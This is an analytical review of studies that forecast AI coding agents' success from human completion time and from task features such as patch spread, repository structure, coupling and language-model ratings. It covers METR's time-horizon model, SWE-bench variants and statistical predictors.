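$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

The term $f(\log_2 T_i)$ is the typical difficulty of tasks that take people as long as task $i$ does. The family term $\xi_{F(i)}$ is how much harder or easier the task's family is than that, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining difference specific to the task. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs by one AI on the same task, since a particular AI may do unexpectedly well or badly on it.

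Suppose a task takes people four hours, but its family is as hard for AIs as typical tasks that take people twice as long, and the task itself is harder than its family by another factor of two. Its latent difficulty is then that of a typical 16-hour task. The invented agent with a four-hour horizon would complete it about 23% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from its human time. Another four-hour task could be as easy as a typical one-hour task, and the agent would complete it 77% of the time. If ranking the two tasks by their number of dependent modules correctly identified the easier one, the AUC on the pair would be 0.77, compared with 0.5 for human time, which is the same for both.

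Any further predictor, including code structure, would have to explain the family and individual terms. The size of these terms can change with human time in the model, so Nguyen and Fithian plot it as a band around the curve instead of giving a single number. They also compare the curve's steepness with a reference line on which human time and everything else matter equally. On that line, difficulty rises by about 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log human time. The square of 0.71 is about a half, so human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty and the family and individual terms for the rest.

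Nguyen and Fithian count human time as a good predictor if the curve is at least about as steep as this line, and they judge that it passes overall. This implies, roughly, that human time accounts for about half or more of the variation in difficulty across a suite of tasks that take from seconds to 30 hours. Among tasks of similar length, human time explains much less of the variation, and between 2 and 30 minutes it explains almost none. Nguyen and Fithian note that a flat curve with widely scattered difficulties could mean that difficulty is hard to predict at all, or that nobody has yet found the right predictor.

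They didn't test whether code structure is that predictor. One could do so by adding a structural measure to the equation for $\theta_i$ and seeing how much the family and individual variation shrinks. METR's suite is poorly suited to this test because some tasks, such as a crossword or a Wikipedia lookup, have no import graph. The family term would also be hard to interpret, because tasks in a family may share a subject, tools and a scoring style, any of which could make them unusually hard.

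If another predictor, used alongside human time, explained some of this variation, many forecasts near 50% would move towards 0 or 100%. A curve fitted to human time alone averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length, so it is flatter than the true relation between difficulty and success.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' estimated abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), so the steady improvement on this suite does not come from the choice of hours as a unit. Forecasters do need hours to infer from the trend which other tasks an agent will be able to do, and a missing important predictor would harm that inference most.

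### Errors in the hours

Some of the variation in agent success that human time doesn't explain may come from inaccurate measurements of human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded to give a valid timing. The long tasks, which matter most for current models, are the most likely to rely on estimates.

In METR's measurements, about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. For the invented agent, an error of a factor of four would change a predicted success rate of 50% to 23% or 77%. Combining the times from four people's successful attempts narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.6 if their errors are independent.

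Random errors in the recorded times also inflate the horizons of the best models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so an agent that completes a "16-hour" task may have done only eight hours' work. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats that result as a rough indication only, and can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for frontier models in general.

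Excluding failed attempts is another source of error. METR has 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in its original suite, of which 286 succeeded, and it uses only the successes to time the tasks. If one engineer finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, the task counts as three hours long. METR replied in its January note that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It accepts that the measured times would be longer if a failed six-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

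ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effect of these problems in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

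The doubling time is so stable because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would double too, and the trend would rise at the same rate. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, whose times would make those tasks look too short, but the public data can't test this. METR also warns that most of its longer tasks have no timed attempts, so if experts consistently misjudge how long those tasks take, it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. It doesn't expect such errors to change the long-run doubling time much, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

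Noise in individual times is the bigger problem for a comparison with code structure, because it makes human time look like a worse predictor than it is and can make structure look useful when it isn't. Suppose METR records a task as two hours long when it really takes six, and the solution touches nine files. An analyst could correctly infer from the file count that the task is hard and conclude that structure adds information, but a more accurate timing would have added the same information. A convincing study would need several successful timings per task, or a model of the timing errors like the one METR used.

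### Whose hours count

METR's figures describe people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of pull requests from METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The contractors had to find out much of what a maintainer already knows, such as what bugs came up before, where things are, and whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

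Using a contractor's completion time instead of a maintainer's can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a fix takes a maintainer 30 minutes. The curve for the invented agent then predicts an 86% chance of success. If a contractor takes five times as long, the prediction based on the contractor's time is 60%, and if the contractor takes 18 times as long, it is 33%. The agents' actual results on the pull requests were consistent with their horizons when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

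Maintainers know which other files have to change along with the one in the bug report. Newcomers have to discover those links, so their completion times probably include more of the difficulty that coupling creates than maintainers' times do. If so, a structural measure should add more to a forecast based on maintainers' hours than to one based on contractors' hours, and two studies could find different values for structure just because they timed different people. No one has tested this, and the contractors may have been slower for other reasons, such as having to set up unfamiliar tools.

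METR's idea of a long task also overlaps with coupling. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. By that reasoning, making the same independent edit in 500 files would be a short task repeated 500 times, while a change whose parts depend on one another would be a long task. METR's longest tasks are therefore likely to involve some interdependence, though not necessarily between files.

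### Existing code and messiness

METR's method page gives no count of tasks set in large existing codebases, but its description of the suite suggests they are a minority. The 66 single-step questions can't involve much existing code, which leaves at most 162 of the 228 tasks. Many of those start from short instructions and a few files, such as working out from examples how to convert data between formats, or fixing the input files for a molecular simulation. Kwa and colleagues mention one task that does involve a large program, fixing a subtle bug in the machine learning library PyTorch. They also write that their tasks usually need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

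METR has defended this design by arguing that self-contained tasks are fair to both people and agents. It also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from large repositories and have rough time estimates, and found that horizons grew exponentially there too. But few tasks in the main suite require changes across an existing program, so the suite's strong link between human time and success provides little evidence about whether that link holds for such changes.

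Kwa and colleagues also tested whether "messiness" helps predict success beyond human time. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that tend to distinguish real work from benchmark tasks, such as limited resources, novelty, and an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. A useful structural predictor would likewise have to distinguish harder tasks from easier ones of the same length.

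Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group. Agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but their success rates rose at similar speeds in both groups, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one. A forecast for messy work would therefore start lower but follow much the same trend, at least over the range of messiness in the suite.

METR's horizon calculation still doesn't account for messiness. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for AIs. Among the improvements it has not yet made, it lists a model that lets the two differ, for example because of messiness. Messiness also combines many properties that people have to judge task by task. The ratings can't show whether coupling or spread across files has its own effect, since a novel task can fit in one file and a routine rename can touch twenty.

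## Statistical models that predict success from task features

Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for agents. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict success from other task properties. Al-Haque and Johnson computed counts from the patch, the repository and the request, and tested them on one agent's attempts at a very large set of tasks. Ge and colleagues had language models rate tasks from four benchmarks and used results from many agents. Neither study included the time people need for each task, so they can show that task features predict success, but not that they predict it better than human time does.

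### One agent on 45,769 tasks

Al-Haque and Johnson used data from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a collection of 258,000 recorded runs meant for training coding models. In each run, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked in the OpenHands scaffold for up to 100 steps. They kept 45,769 tasks, with an average of 4.8 runs per task. The agent succeeded in every run on 49.8% of the tasks, failed in every run on 32.5%, and had mixed results on only 17.7%.

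Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same consistency in 67,074 other runs by this model and scaffold. The intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when attempts at the same task nearly all end the same way, was 0.797. They also tried to predict from the first 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of a run whether it would do better than other attempts at the same task, but did no better than chance. The predictable part of this agent's success therefore seems to lie mostly in the task, which is encouraging for predicting success from features measured in advance.

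Al-Haque and Johnson used 54 features in three groups. The 13 patch features include lines added, lines deleted, the number of hunks and the gap between them. The 14 repository features cover the repository's size, the shape of its directory tree, its tests and how many files share a name. The 27 prompt features measure the length and grammar of the request, such as pronouns per sentence or the depth of nested clauses. The researchers gave these features to XGBoost, a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They then measured how well each group predicted success on held-out tasks.

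| Features used | AUC for at least one success | Variation in pass rate explained |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Prompt | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

The features explain about 41% of the variation in pass rate, the share of a task's runs that succeed. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, which no description of a task could predict.

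Al-Haque and Johnson calculated SHAP values to find out which features the model relied on. A SHAP value is how far one feature moves one prediction up or down from the average, measured in log-odds. The most influential feature was the number of lines deleted, followed by the number of hunks and the average gap between hunks. Higher values of all three pushed predictions towards failure, and together they accounted for 29% of the total influence of all features. Lines deleted typically moved a prediction by 0.41, enough to change a 67% chance of success to 58% or 76%. The fourth feature, the number of top-level directories in the repository, had less than half that influence. The top fourteen features all described the patch or the repository, and the highest-ranked prompt feature came sixteenth.

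Which features best predict success depends on how success is defined. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* found that the lengths of a pull request's description and title ranked above most measures of the size of the change as predictors of whether maintainers merged it.

### Why the linear model did worse, and when wording mattered

A simpler model, logistic regression, had an AUC of only 0.750. It gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results, so an extra hunk always changes the log-odds by the same amount, whether the patch already has 2 hunks or 40 and whether the repository has 5 top-level directories or 50. A decision tree can treat these cases differently, for example by predicting failure only when the patch has many hunks and the repository has many top-level directories. Al-Haque and Johnson found this kind of interaction between the number of hunks and the number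 of top-level directories. They also found it between the number of lines deleted and the gap between hunks.

They conclude that the relation between features and success isn't linear. They standardized the counts but don't mention taking logarithms, so part of the gap between the logistic and tree-based models could come from the scale of the features. Without logarithms, going from 4 deleted lines to 8 changes the logistic model's log-odds only as much as going from 400 to 404. Trees don't have this problem, because they split only on whether a value is above or below a threshold. Refitting the logistic model on logarithms would show how much of the gap is due to scale.

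The wording of the request seemed to matter mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson looked at the 575 test tasks whose predicted chance of success was within 5 percentage points of the average. In 70.3% of them, at least one prompt feature was among the five largest influences on the prediction. The figure was 26.8% for the tenth of tasks with the highest predicted chance of success and 6.8% for the tenth with the lowest.

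Wording can rank among the top five influences more often for middling tasks without having a larger effect on them. A task gets an extreme prediction when several patch and repository features shift the prediction strongly in the same direction. If a pronoun count shifts every prediction by 0.1, it won't make the top five when five other features each shift the prediction by 0.5, but it will when those features are near their average values and have little effect. Even among middling tasks, the largest prompt influence was typically 40% as large as the largest influence from the patch or repository.

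SHAP values also show how much a model uses each feature, which may differ from how much the feature improves its predictions. Across all tasks, adding the 27 prompt features to the other two feature groups raised the AUC by 0.002. Showing that wording matters for middling tasks would require removing the prompt features and checking whether predictions for those tasks get worse.

### Tasks from the same repository

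Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, so a typical test task shares its repository with far more training tasks than the average of 29 tasks per repository would suggest. Together AI took 9,764 tasks from SWE-rebench, which draws on 1,577 repositories, and 37,221 from SWE-smith, which draws on only 124. SWE-smith tasks therefore make up roughly four fifths of the data in the study, with about 300 tasks per repository. A random split puts about 240 of those 300 in the training data and 60 in the test data.

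The tasks in a SWE-smith repository also share the same code, because *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) inserts hundreds of different bugs into one version of each repository. All 300 or so tasks have practically the same number of files, the same directories and the same average file size, so the 14 repository features together identify the project almost as well as its name would. The model can then rely on the agent's record in that project, regardless of what made the tasks there easy or hard.

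Repository features alone reach an AUC of 0.839, even though they can't separate two SWE-smith tasks from the same project. For most of the data, the model can therefore only rank whole projects. Suppose the agent solved 90% of tasks in half of the projects and 40% in the other half. Knowing the project would then give an AUC of about 0.77, so the real projects must differ more than this to reach 0.839. Project size could explain the difference. So could a test setup that rejects nearly every patch in some projects, although Together AI says it counted only tasks that were valid in its environment.

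The small gain from combining the groups also suggests that they contain much of the same information. If patch and repository features were independent and their scores followed a normal distribution, together they would reach an AUC of about 0.92, but they reached only 0.861. Large projects may have larger patches, or some patch features, such as the main edited file's depth in the directory tree, may also help identify the project.

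A decision tree can isolate an individual project with a few thresholds on file count and average file size, which a logistic model with one weight per feature can't do. Some of the gap between 0.750 and 0.863 may therefore come from identifying projects rather than from a complicated relation between structure and difficulty.

Repeating the analysis with all tasks from a repository on the same side of the split, as Srinivasan and colleagues did for their own predictions, would largely settle this. The repeat should also include a baseline that predicts success using only each project's name and its success rate in the training data. If that baseline reaches about 0.84 on the same random split as before, the original result is no evidence that the repository features would help predict success in a new project. For the patch features, one could remove all differences between projects by calculating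 the AUC only from pairs of a success and a failure in the same project.

Al-Haque and Johnson don't address this in their limitations, though they mention that the model may have seen some of the repositories during training and that the code is mostly Python. Their ten-fold cross-validation gave a similar AUC of 0.851, but they don't report keeping repositories separate between training and test data there either.

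### What a hunk means in a synthetic bug

The limitations section also doesn't discuss the mixing of synthetic and real bugs. SWE-rebench tasks come from real changes, but most SWE-smith bugs are artificial. Together AI's collection includes about three quarters of the 50,137 tasks that Yang and colleagues generated.

| How the bug was made | Tasks | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|
| A language model alters a working function or class | 17,887 | 3 |
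| A program makes a random change, such as removing a loop | 15,641 | 5 |
| Several of these bugs combined | 10,092 | 11 |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 4,173 | 24 |
| A language model undoes a real pull request | 2,344 | 14 |

In SWE-smith, a single bug generated by a language model or a program is confined to one function or class. A task can extend further only if it combines several bugs or reverses a real pull request, and about 80% of the tasks of these two kinds are combinations. Yang and colleagues combined two to four bugs from the same file, or two to five from the same directory, without requiring the bugs to be connected.

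So in most of these data, a patch with many separated hunks probably contains several unrelated bugs. An agent that fixes each bug with 90% probability will fix all four in a set only 66% of the time, so more hunks would predict failure even in a program with no coupling between its parts. The request may also make failure more likely, because the language model that wrote it based its example on one randomly chosen failing test, which might demonstrate only one of the four bugs.

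For SWE-smith tasks, the most influential feature, lines deleted, may count the lines the agent has to add. SWE-smith stores the change that causes each bug, and the solution is the reverse of that change. If a bug removes a four-line loop, the stored patch has four deleted lines, but the agent has to add four. Al-Haque and Johnson define the feature as lines removed in the gold patch and don't mention reversing the SWE-smith patches. If they didn't reverse them, their leading result for most tasks is that the agent fails more often when it has to write more missing code. That is plausible, but it concerns how much code is missing, not how widely the fix is spread. Reversing a patch doesn't change its number of hunks, so the hunk count is unaffected.

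Together AI also ran the agent more times on each SWE-rebench task (eight) than on each SWE-smith task (four). At least one run succeeded on 73.9% of SWE-rebench tasks and 64.9% of SWE-smith tasks, although the success rates for single runs were almost equal. A model could use this difference if its inputs revealed a task's source, but predicting from the source alone would give an AUC of only about 0.53, so the difference can't explain much of the overall result. Predictions of whether most runs succeed were also nearly as accurate.

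Fitting the model separately to SWE-rebench and to each kind of SWE-smith bug, after reversing the SWE-smith patches, would show how much the results depend on mixing them. If the number of hunks still predicts failure among real changes of the same size, the link between spread and difficulty is much more convincing. If the link appears only among combined bugs, it mostly reflects the number of bugs.

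Even then, the data would provide little evidence about changes that span many files. Yang and colleagues left out pull requests that changed more than eight files, because at the time no agent had solved a SWE-bench task that required edits to more than six. They also added no hidden tests, so the agent can run the tests that a bug breaks, which are already in the repository. An agent that misses a necessary edit may therefore get a warning that it wouldn't get in ordinary work.

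### Coupling without spread

None of the 54 features measures imports or co-change. Repository size and the number of hunks are at best rough proxies for coupling, because a large repository can consist of independent parts and a patch with many hunks can contain unrelated edits. The study therefore tests size and spread but leaves open whether coupling predicts failure.

A small patch can depend on knowledge of distant code. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that none of them solved. Twelve of these require changing at most ten lines in a single file. In one, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some screens and stores the original value separately. The code that saves the figure records the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again every time someone saves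 and reloads it. The fix takes three lines, but a programmer has to know what the display code does to the resolution to write it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the twelve unsolved tasks with 25 equally small ones that every agent solved. The patches were about the same size, averaging 4.8 and 3.8 changed lines, and none of the patch features differed significantly. The best agents opened the right file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten. Five of the 90 features tested differed significantly, all of them properties of the tests or the request. About that many would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The clearest difference was in the number of tests the fix had to make pass, which averaged 2.4 for the unsolved tasks and 1.2 for the solved ones.

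These twelve cases are extreme, and some may be more unfair than difficult. As Ge and colleagues point out, a benchmark's tests often check behaviour that the problem statement doesn't mention. But the cases show that measures of spread will miss some of the hardest tasks, at least one of which depends on code outside the patch.

SWE-smith's artificial bugs would allow a fairly clean test of coupling, because the program that generates them makes the same kinds of change, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, in many functions of the same project. One could compare bugs of the same kind, size and spread in that project's high and low fan-in modules, so that the main difference would be how much other code depends on the module. However, a bug in a widely used module breaks more tests, which gives the agent more clues.

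Adding human time would be harder, because nobody has timed people on these tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a language model on human difficulty labels to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard, and it agreed with the labels in 75.3% of test cases. These ratings could roughly control for effort, but they are far too coarse to show whether code structure predicts success better than human time does. Testing that would require timing people on at least a sample of the tasks.

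### Predicting latent difficulty from ratings

Ge and colleagues start from the same kind of item response model as Nguyen and Fithian, with abilities $\alpha_j$ and latent difficulties $\theta_i$, but without the factor $\beta$. The probability that agent $j$ solves task $i$ is then

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_j - \theta_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An agent has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is one unit higher. This model has no use for a task that no agent has attempted, because it infers difficulty only from results. Ge and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which they fix the difficulties estimated from known tasks and look for weights that reproduce them from a list of task features $f_i$:

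$$\hat{w}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{w,b} \sum_i \left(\theta_i - w^\top f_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted difficulties, and the second penalizes large weights, which tend to fit noise. The predicted difficulty of a new task is $\hat{w}^\top f + \hat{b}$, which the first equation converts into a probability of success.

The features come in two forms, an embedding and a set of 15 ratings. The embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes internally when it reads the problem statement and the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 gives twelve of the ratings after reading the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch, and GPT-5.4 gives the other three after exploring the repository.

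Several ratings come close to measuring spread and coupling. The standard set includes how much of the codebase a programmer would need to understand or modify, how widely the solution is spread, how large the codebase is and how likely the fix is to have side effects. Ge and colleagues also collected two ratings that describe coupling more directly, the number of components a change would affect and how tightly the change must fit with existing code. They left both out of the standard set, which they chose by hand for consistent usefulness across benchmarks. Their omission is only weak evidence against coupling as a predictor, since the remaining ratings may capture much of the same information.

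A rating is also less specific than a count. If a task looks hard overall, the model rating it may give it high scores for reasoning, debugging and scope alike, so a successful prediction doesn't show which property made the task hard. Al-Haque and Johnson object that such ratings are hard to reproduce, and suggest using their own counts in this kind of statistical model.

### How much each source of information adds

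Ge and colleagues tested their predictors on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro cover changes to existing repositories, GSO covers making code run faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers varied command-line tasks. For the results below, they held out a random fifth of the tasks at a time and gave the predictor increasing amounts of information in the form of ratings. The first row uses only each agent's average success rate. The last row uses difficulties estimated from results on the test tasks themselves, so it is an upper bound for this type of model.

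| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + gold patch | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Known difficulty | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

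The third row corresponds to a forecaster who has a new request and the code, but no tests or solution yet. On three of the benchmarks, this information provides most of the gain that full information would. The exception is GSO, where the problem statement and repository don't help at all and the gold patch matters most, probably because the request states only what to speed up and the difficulty is finding out how.

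The gold patch adds only 0.002 to the AUC on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench when the other sources are available. The structure of the solution could still matter, because a model that reads the problem statement, the code and the tests can often guess where the edits will fall. The sources overlap, so each one's contribution depends on what the predictor already has. On SWE-bench Pro, removing the repository ratings from the full set lowers the AUC from 0.750 to 0.732, a larger loss than from removing the tests or the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the ratings lowers it by only 0.005. The surrounding code may matter more on the harder benchmark, but the ratings could also be helping the model recognise particular projects.

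The scores from Ge and colleagues can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.599 that Al-Haque and Johnson got from the prompt alone, although the problem statement looks much more useful in the work by Ge and colleagues. Their model starts from 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified just by knowing which agents are strong. Al-Haque and Johnson also measured grammatical features such as pronouns and nested clauses, which reveal little about what a request asks for, while Ge and colleagues used a language model, which can judge whether the request hints at the solution or requires specialised knowledge. The low score for prompts therefore shows that grammar predicts success poorly, but the content of a request might predict it better or worse.

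Random splits create some leakage in this study too. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories, and 231 of those tasks come from the web framework Django, according to Together AI. The prompt for the ratings also includes the repository's name. Some of the accuracy on new tasks may therefore come from having other Django tasks in the training data, which show how hard Django tasks usually are.

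### What the drop on unseen benchmarks means for forecasts

Withholding an entire benchmark removes most of this advantage. To combine the other three, which have few agents in common, Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into one part for its language model $m$ and another for its scaffold $s$:

$$P_{msi} = \sigma(\alpha_m + \alpha_s - \theta_i)$$

In a version of the statistical model fitted to all four benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33 and the scaffold SWE-agent has −0.71, for a total of 2.62. The average difficulty is 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. This combination therefore has a predicted chance of about 90% of solving a typical SWE-bench Pro task and 43% of solving a typical GSO task. These figures leave out tasks that no agent solved.

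When SWE-bench Pro was withheld from training, the best predictor's AUC was 0.696, which is 0.125 above the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.101 to 0.147). When GSO was withheld, the predictor's AUC was 0.743, which is 0.105 above the baseline, with a much wider interval (0.040 to 0.166). In both cases, the improvement was a little under 40% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound, about the same as when the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. The information about difficulty in the ratings therefore seems to transfer to new benchmarks. Embeddings transferred less well, and adding them to the ratings made predictions on unseen benchmarks worse.

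A forecaster who applies such a model to a company's private code should expect accuracy closer to 0.70 than to the 0.84 reported for new tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At 0.70, when the model compares a task the agent completed with one it failed, it ranks the failed task as more likely to succeed about three times in ten. That may be good enough to decide which requests to try first, but it is a poor basis for promising that an agent will finish a particular one.

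Predictions for a new codebase may also be badly calibrated. If every task is one unit harder than the model predicts, the AUC stays the same, but the agent will complete only 27% of the tasks to which the model gives a 50% chance. Any time horizon based on those predictions will be too long. Ge and colleagues don't report calibration on unseen benchmarks, and describe the predicted difficulties there as a coarse first estimate, to be refined with results from the new benchmark. A company could likewise run an agent on a sample of its own tasks and use the results to correct the overall difficulty level before relying on individual predictions.

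The statistical model can't predict results for a language model or scaffold it wasn't fitted to, so forecasting how future agents will perform requires extrapolating their ability from a trend. The equations also assume that a rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. This assumption would fail for an agent that got much better only at finding all the places a change affects, because wide changes would become easier relative to narrow ones. Fitting the weights separately to older and newer agents would show whether this has already begun.

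## Comparisons of solved and unsolved tasks across benchmarks

Al-Haque and Johnson did not count imports or past commits, and Ge and colleagues relied on a language model's ratings. Shayanfar and colleagues measured dependencies and version history directly, then compared the tasks that agents solved with those they didn't. Several benchmarks also report how success rates change as patches touch more files or repositories. None of these studies recorded how long people took on the tasks either.

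### Dependencies and history in five benchmarks

Shayanfar and colleagues ran six agent configurations once on each of 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks, 14,922 runs in total. The configurations were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, and three sizes of Qwen 3.5 in Qwen Code. Two of the benchmarks consist mostly of bug fixes and three mostly of new features.

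For each structural measure, they sorted the tasks into up to six groups, from lowest to highest value, and compared how resolved and unresolved runs were distributed across the groups. In all six configurations, resolved runs were concentrated among changes that were less spread out and touched less central code, meaning code with fewer dependencies, fewer recent changes and less complexity.

They expressed the strength of each association as Cramér's V, which is 0 if the groups have no connection with the outcome and 1 if they determine it completely. With two outcomes and $n$ runs, the formula is

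$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $O$ is the number of runs observed in each combination of group and outcome, and $E$ is the number expected if group and outcome were unrelated. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 narrow and 1,000 wide tasks and solves 600 of the narrow ones and 400 of the wide ones. With no association, each of the four combinations would contain 500 runs. The observed counts each differ from 500 by 100, so $\chi^2$ is 4 × 100²/500 = 80, and V is the square root of 80/2,000, or 0.2.

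| Measure of the gold patch | Lowest V of the six configurations | Highest V |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized entropy | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Directory radius | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Recent change frequency | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Fan-out share | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Fan-in share | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Size and complexity of the modified functions | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Added lines as a share of changed lines | 0.15 | 0.22 |

These associations are modest. If half of all runs succeed and the tasks split into two equal groups, a V of 0.14 means success rates of 57% and 43%, and a V of 0.35 means 67.5% and 32.5%. A forecaster who knew only a task's group would have an AUC of 0.57 in the first case and 0.675 in the second. All the associations are statistically significant, but with 2,487 runs per configuration, even weak associations can be. One measure of the agents' behaviour was significant with a V of only 0.07.

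Entropy had the strongest association in every configuration, but this may mostly reflect whether a patch edits one file or several, because every single-file patch has an entropy of 0. The associations for imports and recent changes may also partly reflect the number of files, because Shayanfar and colleagues didn't compare patches that edit the same number of files. Their results therefore don't show whether, for patches that do, an agent is more likely to fail on a widely imported module than on a rarely imported one.

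Recent change frequency also doesn't measure co-change. The association of 0.19 to 0.26 is evidence that agents fail more often on files that have changed often recently, but it doesn't show whether they fail more often on files with a history of changing together.

Runs were resolved more often when the patch almost only added or almost only deleted code than when it mixed the two, so the resolve rate does not simply rise or fall with the share of added lines. Mixed patches may be harder because the agent has to adapt existing behaviour, but they may also come from harder benchmarks.

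Most of an agent's successes can be on narrow tasks even if it fails most narrow tasks. For example, if an agent solves 300 of 1,000 narrow tasks and 20 of 200 wide ones, 94% of its successes are on narrow tasks, but it still fails 70% of the narrow tasks. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore warn against using their distributions to decide which tasks are safe to delegate.

### What pooling the benchmarks can produce

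The tests pool all five benchmarks without adjusting for which benchmark or repository a task comes from, and that alone can create an association. Suppose benchmarks A and B have 1,000 tasks each, and patch width makes no difference to the solve rate within either one. In A, 80% of patches edit a single file and the agent solves 70% of tasks. In B, 20% of patches edit a single file and the agent solves 30% of tasks. In the pooled data, the agent solves 62% of single-file tasks and 38% of the others, which gives a V of 0.24, about as strong as most of the associations in the table.

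The real benchmarks differ in ways that could have this effect. FEA-Bench, which supplies 1,401 of the tasks, gives the agent the names and signatures of the functions to write. FeatBench gives no such hints and includes only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and asks the agent to restore the lost functionality. Each rule affects the shape of the gold patch and, separately, the difficulty of the task.

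Pooling the benchmarks could also hide a real association. FEA-Bench has the least central code of the three feature benchmarks, so if agents do badly on it for unrelated reasons, central code will look easier than it is. Computing the associations separately within each benchmark, and ideally within each repository, would remove much of this problem. Shayanfar and colleagues have published their code, so someone could do this with the existing measures.

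### Changes that agents leave unfinished

Failed runs also tended to produce patches smaller than the gold patch, which is consistent with agents making part of a wide change and stopping. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactorings (changes that reorganise code without changing what it does), provides more direct evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 edited about as many files as the gold patches for changes of up to roughly five files. But the 90th percentile was about 20 files for gold patches and about 10 for the agents' patches. The agents often edited the core files but failed to make the matching edits in calling code, configuration files, documentation and test data.

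However, some wide changes are mostly repetition. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), whose refactoring tasks have gold patches of 35 to 2,073 lines, success fell as patches grew but rose slightly above 571 lines. Many of those largest tasks are mass renames, which an agent can do with bulk edits. Renaming a setting, as in the opening example, may therefore be an easier kind of wide change. A file count can't distinguish such a rename from a change that needs a different decision in every file.

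### How the limit on width has moved

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, May 2025) introduced 1,319 recent issues from 93 Python repositories. The best configuration tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold, solved 19.25% of them. It solved 48% of the tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose patch edited at least three files or more than 100 lines. It solved no task that needed edits to seven or more files.

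Width was far from the only difficulty. Even the smallest fixes failed about half the time, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found very small patches that no agent got right. Repository size seemed to matter too. Success often exceeded 20% in projects with fewer than 100 files and rarely exceeded 5% in projects with more than 500. But repositories that also appear in the original SWE-bench are about twice as large on average as the others, and the agent did better on their tasks (23.0%, compared with 18.9% elsewhere). Zhang and colleagues suspect that models and scaffolds had overfitted to these familiar projects.

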